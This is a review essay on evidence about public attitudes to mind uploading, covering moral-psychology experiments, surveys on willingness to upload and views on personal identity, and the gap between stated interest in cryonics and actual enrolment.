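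The result is odd because nothing sexual happens to Henry. In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues added a question about political orientation, since socially conservative people might be both more easily disgusted by sex and more suspicious of radical change. Conservatives did disapprove more, but sexual disgust still predicted disapproval among people with the same politics. The 2018 paper suggests that the disgust and the disapproval both come from a dislike of treating a person as an object, since some items on the scale describe being the target of somebody else's desire. None of the studies tested this guess.

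*Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, a review chapter from the same group, goes further and describes condemnation of uploading as "motivated by our innate sexual disgust sensitivity mechanisms". The studies can't support that claim because they measured disgust and approval in the same people at about the same time and never tried to change anyone's level of disgust. Most participants also weren't particularly disgusted. When the researchers asked how disgusting or dirty Henry's actions were, the average answer was 2.9 out of 7 in the American pilot and 2.7 in the second library experiment.

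It is similarly unclear whether science fiction increases acceptance of uploading. Reading about uploading may make it seem less strange, so films and novels could gradually increase acceptance, but people who already like radical technology are also more likely to read novels about it. *The shallow of your smile*, a study in which 303 people judged devices that change how a speaker's voice sounds, found that people more familiar with science fiction were also more accepting of these devices. A general liking for new technology would explain this at least as well as familiarity with a particular idea. Purity concerns did not predict disapproval of the voice devices and if anything went with slightly more approval, so the purity result for uploading probably reflects something narrower than dislike of novelty, perhaps an objection to changing the body or the mind.

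### Whether uploading looks like suicide

Henry dies by his own hand, so the researchers expected people who condemn suicide to condemn him too. Instead, they reported that among the 221 library visitors, those who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of the upload. They concluded that people see uploading as a way of extending life rather than dying.

All four statements on the suicide scale favour allowing or considering suicide, for example "People should have the right to take their own lives". According to the method description, the researchers averaged the answers so that a higher score meant more approval of suicide, but the results and discussion treat a higher score as more condemnation. The meaning of the positive regression coefficient (0.15) depends on which description is correct.

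If the description of the method is right, then people who accept suicide were the ones who approved of Henry. The reported finding is then backwards, and the result gives no reason to think that people see uploading as different from suicide. They might see the two as similar and judge them alike, or they might believe that a man may do what he likes with his own body. If the researchers instead reversed the scores before the analysis and described the scale wrongly, the published finding stands.

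Another result in the same analysis supports the first reading. *Tainting the soul* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) found that people with stronger purity concerns condemn suicide more, and these people also disapprove of uploading. If a high score meant condemning suicide, high scorers would tend to have strong purity concerns, which would lower their approval of Henry. Controlling for purity should then make the positive coefficient grow. Instead, it shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 and stopped being significant, as one would expect if high scorers accepted suicide and approved of Henry partly because purity mattered little to them. The argument isn't conclusive, because the researchers added four other moral concerns at the same time, but anyone with the original data could settle the question in a few minutes. Until someone does, the claim that opponents of suicide favour uploading should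 not be used to predict how the public would react to destructive scanning.

The paper's claim about fear of death is also weaker than it looks. People who were more anxious about dying approved more, by 0.14 points for each point of anxiety. Once the model included sexual disgust, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The group found the link in one study and has not tested it again.

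### Belief in an afterlife and a sense of mattering

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* returned to the question of death by asking what participants thought would happen to them afterwards. All 1,007 were native English speakers whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and about 60% had a degree. They divided into three groups of similar size:

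- The 298 who believed that consciousness ends with the body gave Henry an average of 4.58.
- The 369 who were unsure gave him 4.21.
- The 340 who believed in some kind of survival or reincarnation gave him 3.91.

The average across all three groups is about 4.2, just above the midpoint of 4. This average is more useful to a proposed emulation programme than any of the differences between groups. The participants were probably more curious and open-minded than the general public, and they read about an upload that worked perfectly, yet on average they were close to neutral. Believers were less approving than non-believers, but they were also close to neutral. The two groups' averages differ by 0.67 points, while individual scores typically lie about 1.5 points from their group's average. In a random pair of one believer and one non-believer, the non-believer would be the more approving only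 about 63% of the time.

People who felt that their lives mattered also approved less. The researchers measured this feeling with statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Its correlation with approval was −0.19, so it accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Having clear goals and finding life comprehensible also predicted lower approval, but not once the researchers controlled for mattering. The link between mattering and approval looked strongest among people who were unsure about the afterlife, but the confidence intervals for the three groups overlap so much that the difference deserves little weight.

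The simplest explanation is that people who expect to survive death, or to leave something behind, have no use for a digital substitute. But lack of need does not normally lead to disapproval. As the paper points out, most people don't need glasses and do not condemn those who wear them. It therefore also considers whether believers see uploading as suicide, or as making a life-and-death decision that belongs to God. The first idea fits poorly with the group's conclusion in 2018, though it would fit the 2018 data well if the suicide scale ran in the direction the method section describes. The second has some support from outside the group. In seven studies, Waytz and Young (2019), *Aversion to playing God predicts negative moral judgments of technology and science*, found that people condemn scientific procedures that they see as playing God. Nobody has yet asked whether the people who condemn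 uploading see it that way.

### Machiavellianism and the first volunteers

The 2021 paper began from a worry in the AI safety literature that callous or power-hungry people would be especially eager to upload, and would then have minds that could run fast and copy themselves. Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more of Henry. They measured these traits with a short questionnaire for ordinary adults, not a clinical diagnosis. It covers psychopathy (impulsive and callous behaviour), Machiavellianism (calculating self-interest and willingness to manipulate others) and narcissism.

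The prediction mostly failed. Psychopathy was weakly linked to approval in the preregistered model, and the link disappeared when the researchers removed a nonsignificant path from another part of the model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which predicted approval and still did when all three traits were included together. The paper's abstract presents this result as coming from the preregistered model, but the analysis was exploratory. The simple correlations with approval were nearly the same, at 0.18 for Machiavellianism and 0.15 for psychopathy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that manipulative people approve of uploading while psychopathic people are indifferent to it.

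The first library study, however, found no link between approval and honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes not wanting to manipulate people for personal gain. With only 160 participants, it could have missed a correlation as small as 0.18. Even so, the group has shown a link with manipulativeness in one of two samples.

From these results the 2021 paper concludes that uploading could be "adopted disproportionately by individuals with an antisocial personality". But the study measured approval of uploading, not willingness to do it. Someone who cares little about others may see nothing wrong with a scientist risking his own life and still not want to be uploaded himself. He may also think well of Henry for ignoring the permit rules. Participants who found it acceptable to kill or injure one person to save several others also tended to approve more (a correlation of 0.26), which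 again could reflect a relaxed attitude to rules when the result is good.

Even if approval did measure willingness to upload, the effect would be modest. Suppose that scores on both scales follow a bell curve, and that the tenth of people who approve most are the ones who would upload. With a correlation of 0.18, about 16% of them would come from the most Machiavellian tenth of the population, compared with 10% if there were no link. This doesn't suggest that most candidates would be manipulative, but it is still a reason to screen the first ones, because one manipulative person with 10,000 copies could do a great deal of damage.

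The people most likely to volunteer may differ from those in the sample. Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that he had spent much of his adult life around self-identified transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and had noticed how different their values were. His study did not specifically recruit self-identified transhumanists, and the paper recommends repeating it with a sample of them.

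### Repetition by others

No independent team is known to have replicated these experiments. Within the group's own work, the findings on purity and science fiction have held up in four samples, and the finding on sexual disgust in three. The findings on Machiavellianism, afterlife belief and mattering all rest on the single sample of 1,007. The group seems to have moved on to other topics. The University of Turku staff pages *Michael Laakasuo* and *Maria-Anna Drosinou* list no new upload experiment after 2023, although both list a 2025 comment on human enhancement and Drosinou's includes a study of AI-assisted decisions about euthanasia.

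Planners may be able to learn some of what they want to know from existing data. The researchers deposited the 2018 and 2021 datasets in a public repository, and 1,007 people responded to the statement that the law should not allow what Henry did. Counting how many agreed would give a rough measure of support for a ban, at least on unlicensed uploading.

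## Surveys on whether people would upload, and whether they think they would survive

The Helsinki researchers asked people to judge a man who uploaded himself, but did not ask them directly whether they would do the same. Angela Thornton, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, has asked two groups of people that question, and *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) compares their answers.

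### Two surveys at Nottingham

*Mind uploading* (Thornton, 2021), a public data record, covers 82 people, mainly in the UK, who completed an online questionnaire in spring 2020. Just over a quarter said they would upload if their physical body were dying, almost twice as many said they would not, and the rest were unsure. In a second group of 128 people, who took part between February 2023 and February 2024, 38% said they would upload, and many were again unsure.

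The figures on willingness are too weak to support Thornton and colleagues' conclusion that favourability towards uploading has "significantly increased". The difference between the two samples is about 11 percentage points. Even if both had been drawn at random from the same population, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −2 to 24, so chance alone could explain the difference. The samples were also not random. Thornton recruited most of the second sample through Prolific, which the Helsinki group also used, and some people in that sample spoke English as a second language.

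The second group had also spent much longer thinking about uploading. They spent an average of 71 minutes on Afterlives, a website Thornton built that used clips from existing productions to tell the stories of two uploaded men. Nathan, from the Amazon comedy *Upload*, is a software developer who dies at 27 after a car accident and lives on as an avatar in a virtual resort. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes up in 2104, after a meteor has destroyed all of Earth except an underwater base. Very few participants had seen the series or played the game.

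Watching two sympathetic uploaded characters for an hour could easily make uploading more attractive. It could also put people off, since one clip shows Simon realising that he is a copy left behind while another version of him escapes into space. A control group that answered the same questions without seeing the clips would have shown their effect, but Thornton and colleagues had no money for one and acknowledge that its absence weakens the study.

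Thornton has also interviewed the same people repeatedly over several years, as she explains in The Conversation's *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible*. Repeated interviews are a better way to learn whether individuals change their minds, but measuring a change in public opinion would require giving the same 2020 questionnaire to a large new sample recruited in the same way.

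Whether the true figure is 26% or 38% matters little for most emulation-first strategies. Either would supply far more than ten or even a few hundred volunteers, even if only one in ten thousand of the willing went through with it, but would fall well short of the majority that mass uploading needs. Both figures come from people who were imagining that they were about to die, so they are weak evidence of how many healthy people would agree to a destructive scan.

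### Hopes and fears

Participants in the second survey chose the three most appealing features of uploading from a list and ranked them, then did the same for the most worrying. A first place earned three points, a second place two and a third place one. The highest scores were:

| Hope | Points | Fear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
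| Increased happiness and well-being | 98 | Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |
| New perspectives and experiences | 62 | Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs | 64 |
| No physical limitations | 59 | Ownership of one's mind | 64 |

Being there for loved ones was by far the most popular reason. Each participant could give it at most three points, so at least 55 of the 128 must have put it in their top three. Family was also the most common answer when Thornton asked an open-ended question about what would make life as an upload worth living. More public-spirited reasons were less popular but not negligible. Preserving brilliant minds scored 59 points, and helping humanity to survive scored 48. Enhanced cognitive abilities, which matter most to anyone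 who wants emulations to do research, scored only 32.

The fears were more evenly spread. Fears about what other people might do to an upload (abuse, hacking and ownership) received 225 of the 717 points, or 31%, while the fear of being just a copy received 9%. If these participants are at all typical, enforceable protections for emulations would reassure more people than a philosophical argument about identity. A programme would also have to explain why its operators should be allowed to restart a copy whenever it lost enthusiasm, which is close to what people said they feared.

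Participants also disliked most of the forms an upload could realistically take. Just over half wanted a physical body, and many others said it depended on the body. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice, and a robot body appealed to few. Thornton and colleagues suggest that developers consider organic or hybrid bodies, which nobody knows how to make for an emulation.

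This is awkward for plans that rely on fast emulated researchers. To an emulation running at 100 times human speed, a one-second movement of a physical body would seem to take 100 seconds. The emulation would have to spend most of its life in a virtual environment, so these plans would offer volunteers the kind of existence participants liked least.

Avatars are more popular as tools. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 Dubai residents about avatars that extend a living person's abilities. Most of the proposed uses had more than 40% approval, and 58.1% of respondents supported using avatars to experience new senses. Unlike an upload, however, a person who operates an avatar can stop using it and still have their original body.

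Control also seems to explain participants' views on living forever. When Thornton offered a choice between immortality and "a fixed term of extra life which you decide", 41% chose the fixed term and over a third chose immortality. Just under a quarter wanted neither, including one who saw "a charm in becoming compost". Those who preferred a fixed term often said that immortality would be lonely or boring, or would leave them with no way to die. One participant attracted to immortality wanted it only with the option of ending it. The question therefore mixed the length of life with the power to end it, and answers about longer life are already sensitive to wording. Offering emulations a guaranteed right to be switched off might satisfy many people in both the fixed-term and immortality groups.

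About three-quarters of participants therefore chose some form of extra life, but only 38% said they would upload. Some of the others were unsure rather than opposed. The gap suggests that many people would like more life but have doubts about getting it by uploading.

### A national survey in the United States

The best evidence on how a whole population feels about uploading comes from Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults with quotas for sex, age, race, education, income and region. Respondents rated their support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system" from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). This question comes closest to measuring approval, and it may be the nearest available measure of whether taxpayers would back a large programme.

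The average was 1.72, a little below the midpoint of 2, and the sample was large enough that sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Respondents viewed terraforming (changing another planet so that humans can live on it) more favourably, with an average of 2.28. They thought the two technologies about equally likely to be developed (1.76 for uploading and 1.72 for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 3), so plausibility does not explain the gap. They seem to find uploading less desirable. However, all respondents answered the uploading questions first, and the reverse order might have changed the gap.

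Although the average was near the middle, the spread of the answers suggests that many people have strong feelings. The standard deviation was 1.37, close to the 1.41 that would result if a fifth of respondents had chosen each of the five possible answers. It would have been close to zero if nearly everyone had chosen the middle one. A programme would therefore probably have a sizeable group of supporters and a sizeable group of firm opponents from the start.

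Following science news predicted support more strongly than any other media habit. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 3 went with 0.42 points more support for uploading. The model predicts that someone who follows science and technology news very closely will score about 1.3 points higher than someone who doesn't follow it at all, enough to put the two on opposite sides of the midpoint. The link with support for terraforming was almost the same size (0.41), so science news may attract people who already like ambitious technology rather than win them over to emulation.

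People who watched more science fiction also supported uploading more, by 0.31 points for each step on a four-step scale of viewing frequency. The Helsinki group had found a similar link, as had Thornton in her 2020 survey, so three research teams using different questions now agree on it. Brewer and Cuddy also found that people who become more absorbed in science fiction don't support uploading more, though absorption did predict support for terraforming. Like the Helsinki studies, their survey can't show whether watching science fiction changes attitudes.

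Men supported uploading more than women, and younger people more than older people. People with higher incomes supported it slightly less, which is a little surprising, since uploading would presumably be expensive at first and Thornton's participants worried that only the rich would get it. The income result is one of many that the researchers tested, so it may not replicate.

Neither political ideology nor the importance of religion in a person's life predicted support. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, by contrast, believers in an afterlife approved less of uploading than non-believers did. The two results may be compatible, because people can consider religion important without believing in an afterlife, and judging what one scientist did to himself is different from deciding whether a technology should be developed. Some of Thornton's participants objected on religious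 grounds, saying, for example, that God had planned the length of their lives. Such objections can matter greatly to the people who hold them without producing a large average difference between religious and secular people.

The null result on ideology is more encouraging for supporters of emulation. It suggests that uploading had not become a partisan issue in the United States by early 2024, though few politicians had given voters a reason to take sides.

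Polls on whether people would upload are hard to find outside Britain and America, and newer polls tend to be about something else. TechRadar's *'Our mind isn't a dataset'* describes one by the company EduBrain, which covered 3,000 people in three generations. A third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves using AI after death, compared with 10% of Generation X. The article is mostly about chatbots trained on a person's messages, which need no brain scan, so the poll can't show how many people would accept a scan. The results do fit the pattern of older people being less interested.

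### Whether the emulation would be the same person

People who refuse to upload may believe that they would die and a computer would then run something that resembled them. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, often using a thought experiment that Derek Parfit made famous. A machine on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body in the process. It sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body from new atoms. The person who steps out remembers leaving Earth, but it isn't obvious that the traveller has survived.

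The answer depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. On a biological view, survival requires the same living brain, so neither the traveller nor an uploaded person survives. On a psychological view, survival requires continuity of memory and character, which a good enough copy would provide. A third view holds that a person continues as whatever is most similar to the original.

Copying is a problem for the psychological view. Suppose that a laboratory scans Ruth after her death and starts two emulations. The operators could delete one while the other kept running, so the emulations must be two people, and two people can't both be Ruth. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, compares this to identical twinning, which happens to roughly one early embryo in 200. Neither twin is the very same individual as the original embryo, and one could say that the twins replaced it.

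Some philosophers reply that a person can branch. On this view, both emulations are continuations of Ruth because they share her memories and character, even though they start to differ as soon as their experiences do. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some defenders of emulation think that each branch immediately becomes a separate person and that ending it would be a death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch may be acceptable in some circumstances if its memories survive. A plan to run 10,000 copies of a volunteer for a single project and then delete them would cause 10,000 deaths on the first view but might be acceptable on the second if the copies' memories were kept.

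In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about 100 philosophical questions, though each philosopher answered only some of them. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the uploading question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" McKenzie and colleagues asked the 22 brain-preservation practitioners in their survey whether an ideal emulation would revive them and let their experience continue. Practitioners with no interest in preservation for themselves answered as they thought someone they knew would.

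| Who answered | Case | Survival | Death or no revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% |
| Philosophers | Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| Brain-preservation practitioners | Ideal emulation of a preserved brain | 73% | 23% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave some other answer. In each group the percentages include people who only leaned towards a view.

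The two rows for philosophers are worth comparing because the teletransporter, like uploading, destroys the original and builds a copy. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that philosophers who think people survive one tend to think they survive the other. But the proportion who answered "death" was 14 percentage points higher for uploading. Only the teletransporter builds a living body, so some philosophers probably object less to copying than to the idea that a computer could be conscious or continue a biological person's life. The comparison is rough because different sets of philosophers answered the two questions. The phrase "brain replaced by digital emulation" also doesn't specify whether the replacement happens all at once or neuron by neuron, which might affect the answer.

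In the same survey, 45% of philosophers said that they would choose immortality and 41% said that they would not, so a shared distaste for living longer does not explain their scepticism about uploading. Many would apparently like to live on but don't think that they would survive uploading.

The practitioners are much more optimistic, but there are only 22 of them and they are far from neutral. Sixteen at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would be revival, and five leaned the other way or rejected the idea. Many have spent years working on preservation, and people who regard emulation as death have less reason to join a field where it is widely seen as the most likely route to revival. Even cryonicists are divided. In a 2023 survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

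The practitioners are also more optimistic than outsiders about the technology. On average, they gave a 62% probability that emulation would one day be technically able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, the median doctor gave only a 25.5% probability that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain for revival. Revival requires more than keeping this information, so the real disagreement is even larger than the gap between the two figures.

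There is less evidence on ordinary people's views. In the second Nottingham survey, 28% said that they would accept existing as a copy, while most would accept surviving only as the original. Thornton asked this after showing the clip in which Simon is left behind and says that the copies are "not us". The clip makes being copied look very unappealing, so 28% may be too low for people who have not seen it.

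Thornton and colleagues think that their participants' views come closest to the branching theory, but the answers only weakly support this. Only a minority considered life as an upload a direct continuation of their previous selves, and the most popular description, a new chapter in their lives, is vague. Participants most often felt that they would have lost themselves, yet a majority thought that the new existence would be worth living. People may not have a settled theory of personal identity, and may be able to value a future even if they are unsure whether they would exist in it.

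People seem to worry about their identity particularly when a technology changes the brain. In a French survey described in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les fantasmes et les craintes des Français*, 60% thought it desirable to attach a robotic arm to a human body, but 85% would refuse electronic components in the brain for fear of losing their identity. An implant leaves nearly all of the brain in place, so many of those who refused would probably expect not to survive having the whole brain replaced.

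### Agreeing without expecting to survive

People who think "it would not be me" might still agree to be scanned, because they could have reasons to upload other than living longer. People leave their bodies to medical schools without expecting to benefit, and someone could leave her brain to an emulation project for similar reasons.

A simple model separates the reasons. Let *p* be the probability a woman gives to surviving as the emulation, and *V* the value she would place on that life if she did survive. *V* is negative if she expects the life to be worse than death. Let *B* be the value to her of what the emulation would do for other people, and *c* the cost of agreeing, such as money, distress to her family or a more complicated death. She has reason to agree if:

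*p* × *V* + *B* > *c*

If she is certain she won't survive, *p* is zero and she agrees whenever *B* is greater than *c*. Suppose *B* is 8 and *c* is 5 on some personal scale, so she agrees, purely as a gift. Her brother has the same *B* and *c*, but he thinks he has a 50% chance of waking up in the computer and is afraid of what its owners might do to him, so his *V* is −20. His total is −10 + 8, or −2, which is less than 5, so he refuses.

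McKenzie and colleagues similarly write that concerns about personal safety could be greater for people who believe that the emulation would "be them". Whoever controls the computer could mistreat anyone running on it. Mental abuse was the greatest fear in the Nottingham survey, so fear of mistreatment may well be a common reason for refusing to upload. If it is, persuading people that they would survive could make some of them less willing to do it.

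The model leaves out concern for the emulation. The sister might think the emulation would be someone else and still be horrified at the thought of that person suffering. Her *B* would then fall, possibly below *c*. Doubts about identity don't remove the need for protections, because most people also object to the torture of strangers.

The timing of the scan greatly affects *c*. If a person has already died of natural causes, the scan takes nothing from her that she could have used. If technicians must start before her heart stops, she loses her last hours or days, and a healthy volunteer would lose decades. "It would not be me" is therefore a very strong reason to refuse a scan at forty, but a weak one after death.

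People already make limited gifts of this kind. *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin, 2024), a report for the British religious think tank Theos, describes HereAfter AI, an app whose users record stories and memories so that relatives can later talk to a virtual version of them. Its founder, James Vlahos, launched it after learning that his father had terminal cancer. A user who doesn't believe she will live on in the app may still use it because she thinks her children might like to hear from her.

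Being there for loved ones, the most popular hope in Thornton's list, could express the same motive, but the wording is ambiguous. A father may want his children to have someone who knows and loves them, which a perfect copy could provide whether or not it was him. He may also want to watch them grow up himself, which would require him to survive as the copy. Neither Thornton and colleagues nor Brewer and Cuddy report asking whether people would agree to emulation to benefit others if they were certain not to survive. That question would be easy to add to a survey, and for a project that needs only a few dozen donors, it would be more useful than another question about immortality.

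Relatives may not want an emulation of someone who has died. Mladin quotes Kirsten Smith, a clinical researcher at Oxford, who says that efforts to stay close to a dead person are associated with poorer mental health and may get in the way of accepting the loss. That research concerns grief in general. An emulation that could hold a conversation and remember a family holiday might comfort a widow more than a recording could, or it might make it much harder for her to accept that her husband had died. If she believed the emulation was her husband, she might not think she had lost him.

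A gift to science avoids that problem, but it makes it harder to say whether consent covers the copies. Unlike a kidney donor, a brain donor who is certain that the emulation will not be her is knowingly consenting on behalf of someone else. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents observed that a faithful emulation would share the original's attitude to being emulated. If the donor was sure that no emulation could be her, her emulation might be distressed to learn that it was one. A careful project might therefore turn down some people who were willing to donate with no hope of surviving.

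## Cryonics: stated interest and actual enrolment

Cryonics is the closest thing to uploading after death that people can already buy. A customer agrees to a procedure that will begin after her legal death, arranges to pay for it, and relies on strangers to bring her back by a method that doesn't exist yet, possibly emulation. Comparing stated interest in cryonics with enrolment is therefore the best available guide to how many people who say they would upload would actually do it.

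### What people say about being preserved

The largest American survey comes from Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*. They analysed 1,478 responses, though the figure in their abstract is 1,487. They recruited respondents in July 2020 through Craigslist, a classified-ads website, and offered them a chance to win a $100 gift card. Half of the respondents were 33 or younger, and nearly a third earned less than $20,000 a year. The advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which may have attracted people who already had opinions about it.

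The researchers had a stake in cryonics. The paper gives their affiliation as the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss body that supports preservation, and the foundation's own review board approved the study. One of the researchers, Emil Kendziorra (the paper misspells his name), also co-founded Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that sells preservation.

Three-quarters of respondents had heard of cryonics. Their interest depended heavily on how much commitment the question implied:

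| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Cryonics is exciting and I intend to look into it | 48% |
| I would be interested in talking to a company about signing up | 39% |
| I have not signed up, but I'm interested | 20% |
| I intend to be cryopreserved when I die | 6% |
| I intend it and have taken some step to formalise it | about 1% |

The last row follows from the finding that 81% of those who intended to be preserved had done nothing about it. Even 1% must be too high for the whole country, because it would mean that more than two million American adults had taken a step towards being preserved. Some respondents may have counted telling a relative as a step.

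Surveys elsewhere also found a substantial minority interested. In a 2014 German survey by Kaiser and colleagues, which Gillett and colleagues summarise, 47% had heard of cryonics and 24% could imagine having it done to themselves. YouGov asked Britons whether they would be frozen if money were no object, and 13% said yes. Men were twice as likely to agree as women (18% against 9%), and 25% of people aged 18 to 24 agreed, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. The British figure is probably the lowest because YouGov asked whether people would do it, a more demanding question than whether they could imagine it.

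*An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger, 1998) collected 517 responses from readers of an internet newsletter, fewer than 1% of its subscribers. On average, respondents agreed that cryonics was exciting and that they intended to look into it further. Gillett and colleagues used the same statement 22 years later, and nearly half of their respondents agreed.

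### How many have enrolled

Gillett and colleagues put the number of people preserved at about 400, and the number of living people with legal and financial arrangements at about 3,100. More recent figures for the three main providers appear in CryoComparisons' *All American Cryonics Providers*:

| Provider | Living members | People preserved | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor (US) | 1,442 | 248 | February 2025 |
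| Cryonics Institute (US) | 1,995 | 268 | March 2025 |
| Tomorrow Biostasis (Germany) | over 750 | 20 | March 2024 |

The three have about 4,200 living members between them. Some published figures are higher, but they seem to count different things. The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members in December 2024. That probably includes the 264 people it had already frozen, since its living members and patients in the table add up to 2,263. Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* reported that Alcor had passed 1,500 members. That total may include basic members, who don't need to have any funding in place, according to Alcor's *FAQ*.

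The most recent worldwide count of people preserved is 740, including 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia. It comes from Igor Artyukhov, scientific director of the Russian provider KrioRus, and Sputnik reported it in October 2026. The US figure looks about right, because Alcor and the Cryonics Institute had 516 patients between them in early 2025. When Badger ran his survey in 1998, about 100 people had been frozen and 700 to 800 had signed up. Both numbers have since grown more than fivefold but are still tiny.

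### The size of the gap

Britain has more than 50 million adults, so YouGov's 13% represents over six million people. If every cryonics member in the world were British, there would still be only about one member for every 1,500 Britons who said they would do it. Gillett and colleagues calculate that the United States has one formal arrangement for every 6,774 people who intend to be preserved.

These ratios slightly exaggerate the gap, because a willing 25-year-old may reasonably plan to sign up at 60. It is fairer to compare preservations with deaths. About 600,000 people die in Britain each year, most of them over 65. If 4% of them were preserved, matching the share of over-65s who told YouGov they were willing, Britain alone would have about 24,000 preservations a year, compared with 740 worldwide since the first in 1967.

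The gap between stated interest and enrolment is a serious problem for any strategy that depends on mass uploading. In the second Nottingham survey, 38% said they would upload if they were dying. If one in 1,500 people who say this followed through, a country the size of Britain would produce about 13,000 uploads, and the true number would probably be much lower because most cryonics members live elsewhere. A proven technology might do far better than an unproven one, but the survey answers alone are no reason to expect millions of uploads.

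### Price and paperwork

Survey respondents cite price more than almost any other reason for not signing up for cryonics. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, 39% said they hadn't signed up because it was too expensive. The only more common reason was never having thought about it, at 49%. Badger's respondents agreed more strongly that cryonics was too expensive for them than with any other objection.

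Alcor charges $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000, but a standby team from another company adds about $60,000. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation of the brain at $45,000, with no sign-up fee.

Most members pay through life insurance, which makes the monthly cost look modest. Fortune (2024) described a Tomorrow Biostasis subscription at about $50 a month, and CryoComparisons estimates that a healthy 35-year-old might pay $25 to $45 a month for a $200,000 term policy. But a term policy pays out only if the holder dies within a fixed period, which most healthy 35-year-olds will outlive. Alcor requires lifelong cover, which costs more. In *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, Mike Darwin guessed that a 35-year-old who chose whole-body preservation with Alcor would give up $500,000 to $750,000 in 2010 dollars,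 counting dues and the investment returns lost on the premiums.

But price can't explain most of the reluctance. When YouGov told people to ignore it, 87% still didn't say yes. Many people who complain about the price also don't know what it is. Two-fifths of Gillett and colleagues' respondents guessed less than $25,000, which is below what any of the main providers charges.

Paperwork matters mainly to people who have already decided in favour of cryonics. Alcor's contracts run to about 60 pages and require two witnesses who are not relatives, plus a notary in every state but California, according to the LessWrong forum guide *RE Alcor Lifetime Membership. Is it worth it?* In the general sample, 23% said that signing up was too complex or that they didn't know how, and 18% said they could do it later. Badger's respondents mildly disagreed that legal arrangements made cryonics more trouble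 than it was worth.

Many cryonics enthusiasts delay signing up. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* summarises a survey of 244 people involved in cryonics, mostly from online communities, of whom only about 55% had fully signed up. If nearly half of the people who know about cryonics and generally like it haven't finished the process, a survey respondent considering it for the first time is very unlikely to finish it.

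### Doubt that it works

Refusing cryonics correlates most clearly with doubting that it will work. In the YouGov poll, 70% of Britons thought that nobody frozen so far would ever be revived, and only 6% of this group were willing to be frozen themselves. Among the 14% who expected at least some revivals, 48% were willing. But liking the idea of cryonics may also make it easier to believe in.

In the same figures, about a third of the willing think that everyone frozen so far is permanently dead, so they must expect better methods or feel they have nothing to lose. Slightly more than half of the believers wouldn't be frozen even for free. Some of them may doubt that they would be among those revived, but the rest must object to something other than the price or the science.

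Badger asked what would make people feel more favourable towards cryonics. Reviving a human came first, averaging 2.52 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), ahead of a lower price at 2.85. Reviving a dog (3.20) or a mouse (3.30) would not help much. Gillett and colleagues cite Badger to support their view that cost and social acceptance matter most, but they leave human revival out of his ranking. Including it makes doubt about whether cryonics works look at least as important as cost.

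Much of the doubt about cryonics concerns institutions rather than biology. When asked about the most significant risks to revival, 48% of Gillett and colleagues' respondents chose the company going out of business, while 25% chose the crudeness of present methods. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts how an early cryonics organisation ran out of money and left its clients to thaw. Its successors began to require enough payment in advance to cover storage indefinitely. An emulation project that stored brains for later scanning would also need a way to fund storage for decades.

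### Spouses and waking alone

Cryonicists often say that a hostile spouse stops people from enrolling, and Darwin lists marital discord and disruption to a family's grieving among the drawbacks of cryonics. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the survey of 244 enthusiasts, about 85% of respondents were men, only 37% were married, and very few had persuaded a spouse or close relative to join. Badger's respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that their own preservation would be too hard or weird for their family and friends. Nobody seems to have counted how many people would have enrolled if their spouse hadn't objected.

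The difference between men and women would by itself divide many couples. If YouGov's figures applied to married people, and spouses' views were unrelated, 91% of willing men would have a wife who was not willing to be frozen. Couples tend to think alike, so the true share is probably lower. A wife who doesn't want to be frozen may not object to her husband doing it, but she may be upset that he is planning a future without her.

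The most common concern among Gillett and colleagues' respondents was that their loved ones wouldn't be there when they woke, which worried 45%. By comparison, 32% worried that the chance of success was low, and 29% feared that they wouldn't understand the society they woke up in. The same proportion said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if their loved ones did too. Emulation might ease the fear of waking alone if it came soon, because someone emulated within a few years of death would still have living friends, but after a century's wait it would be no better than cryonics in this respect.

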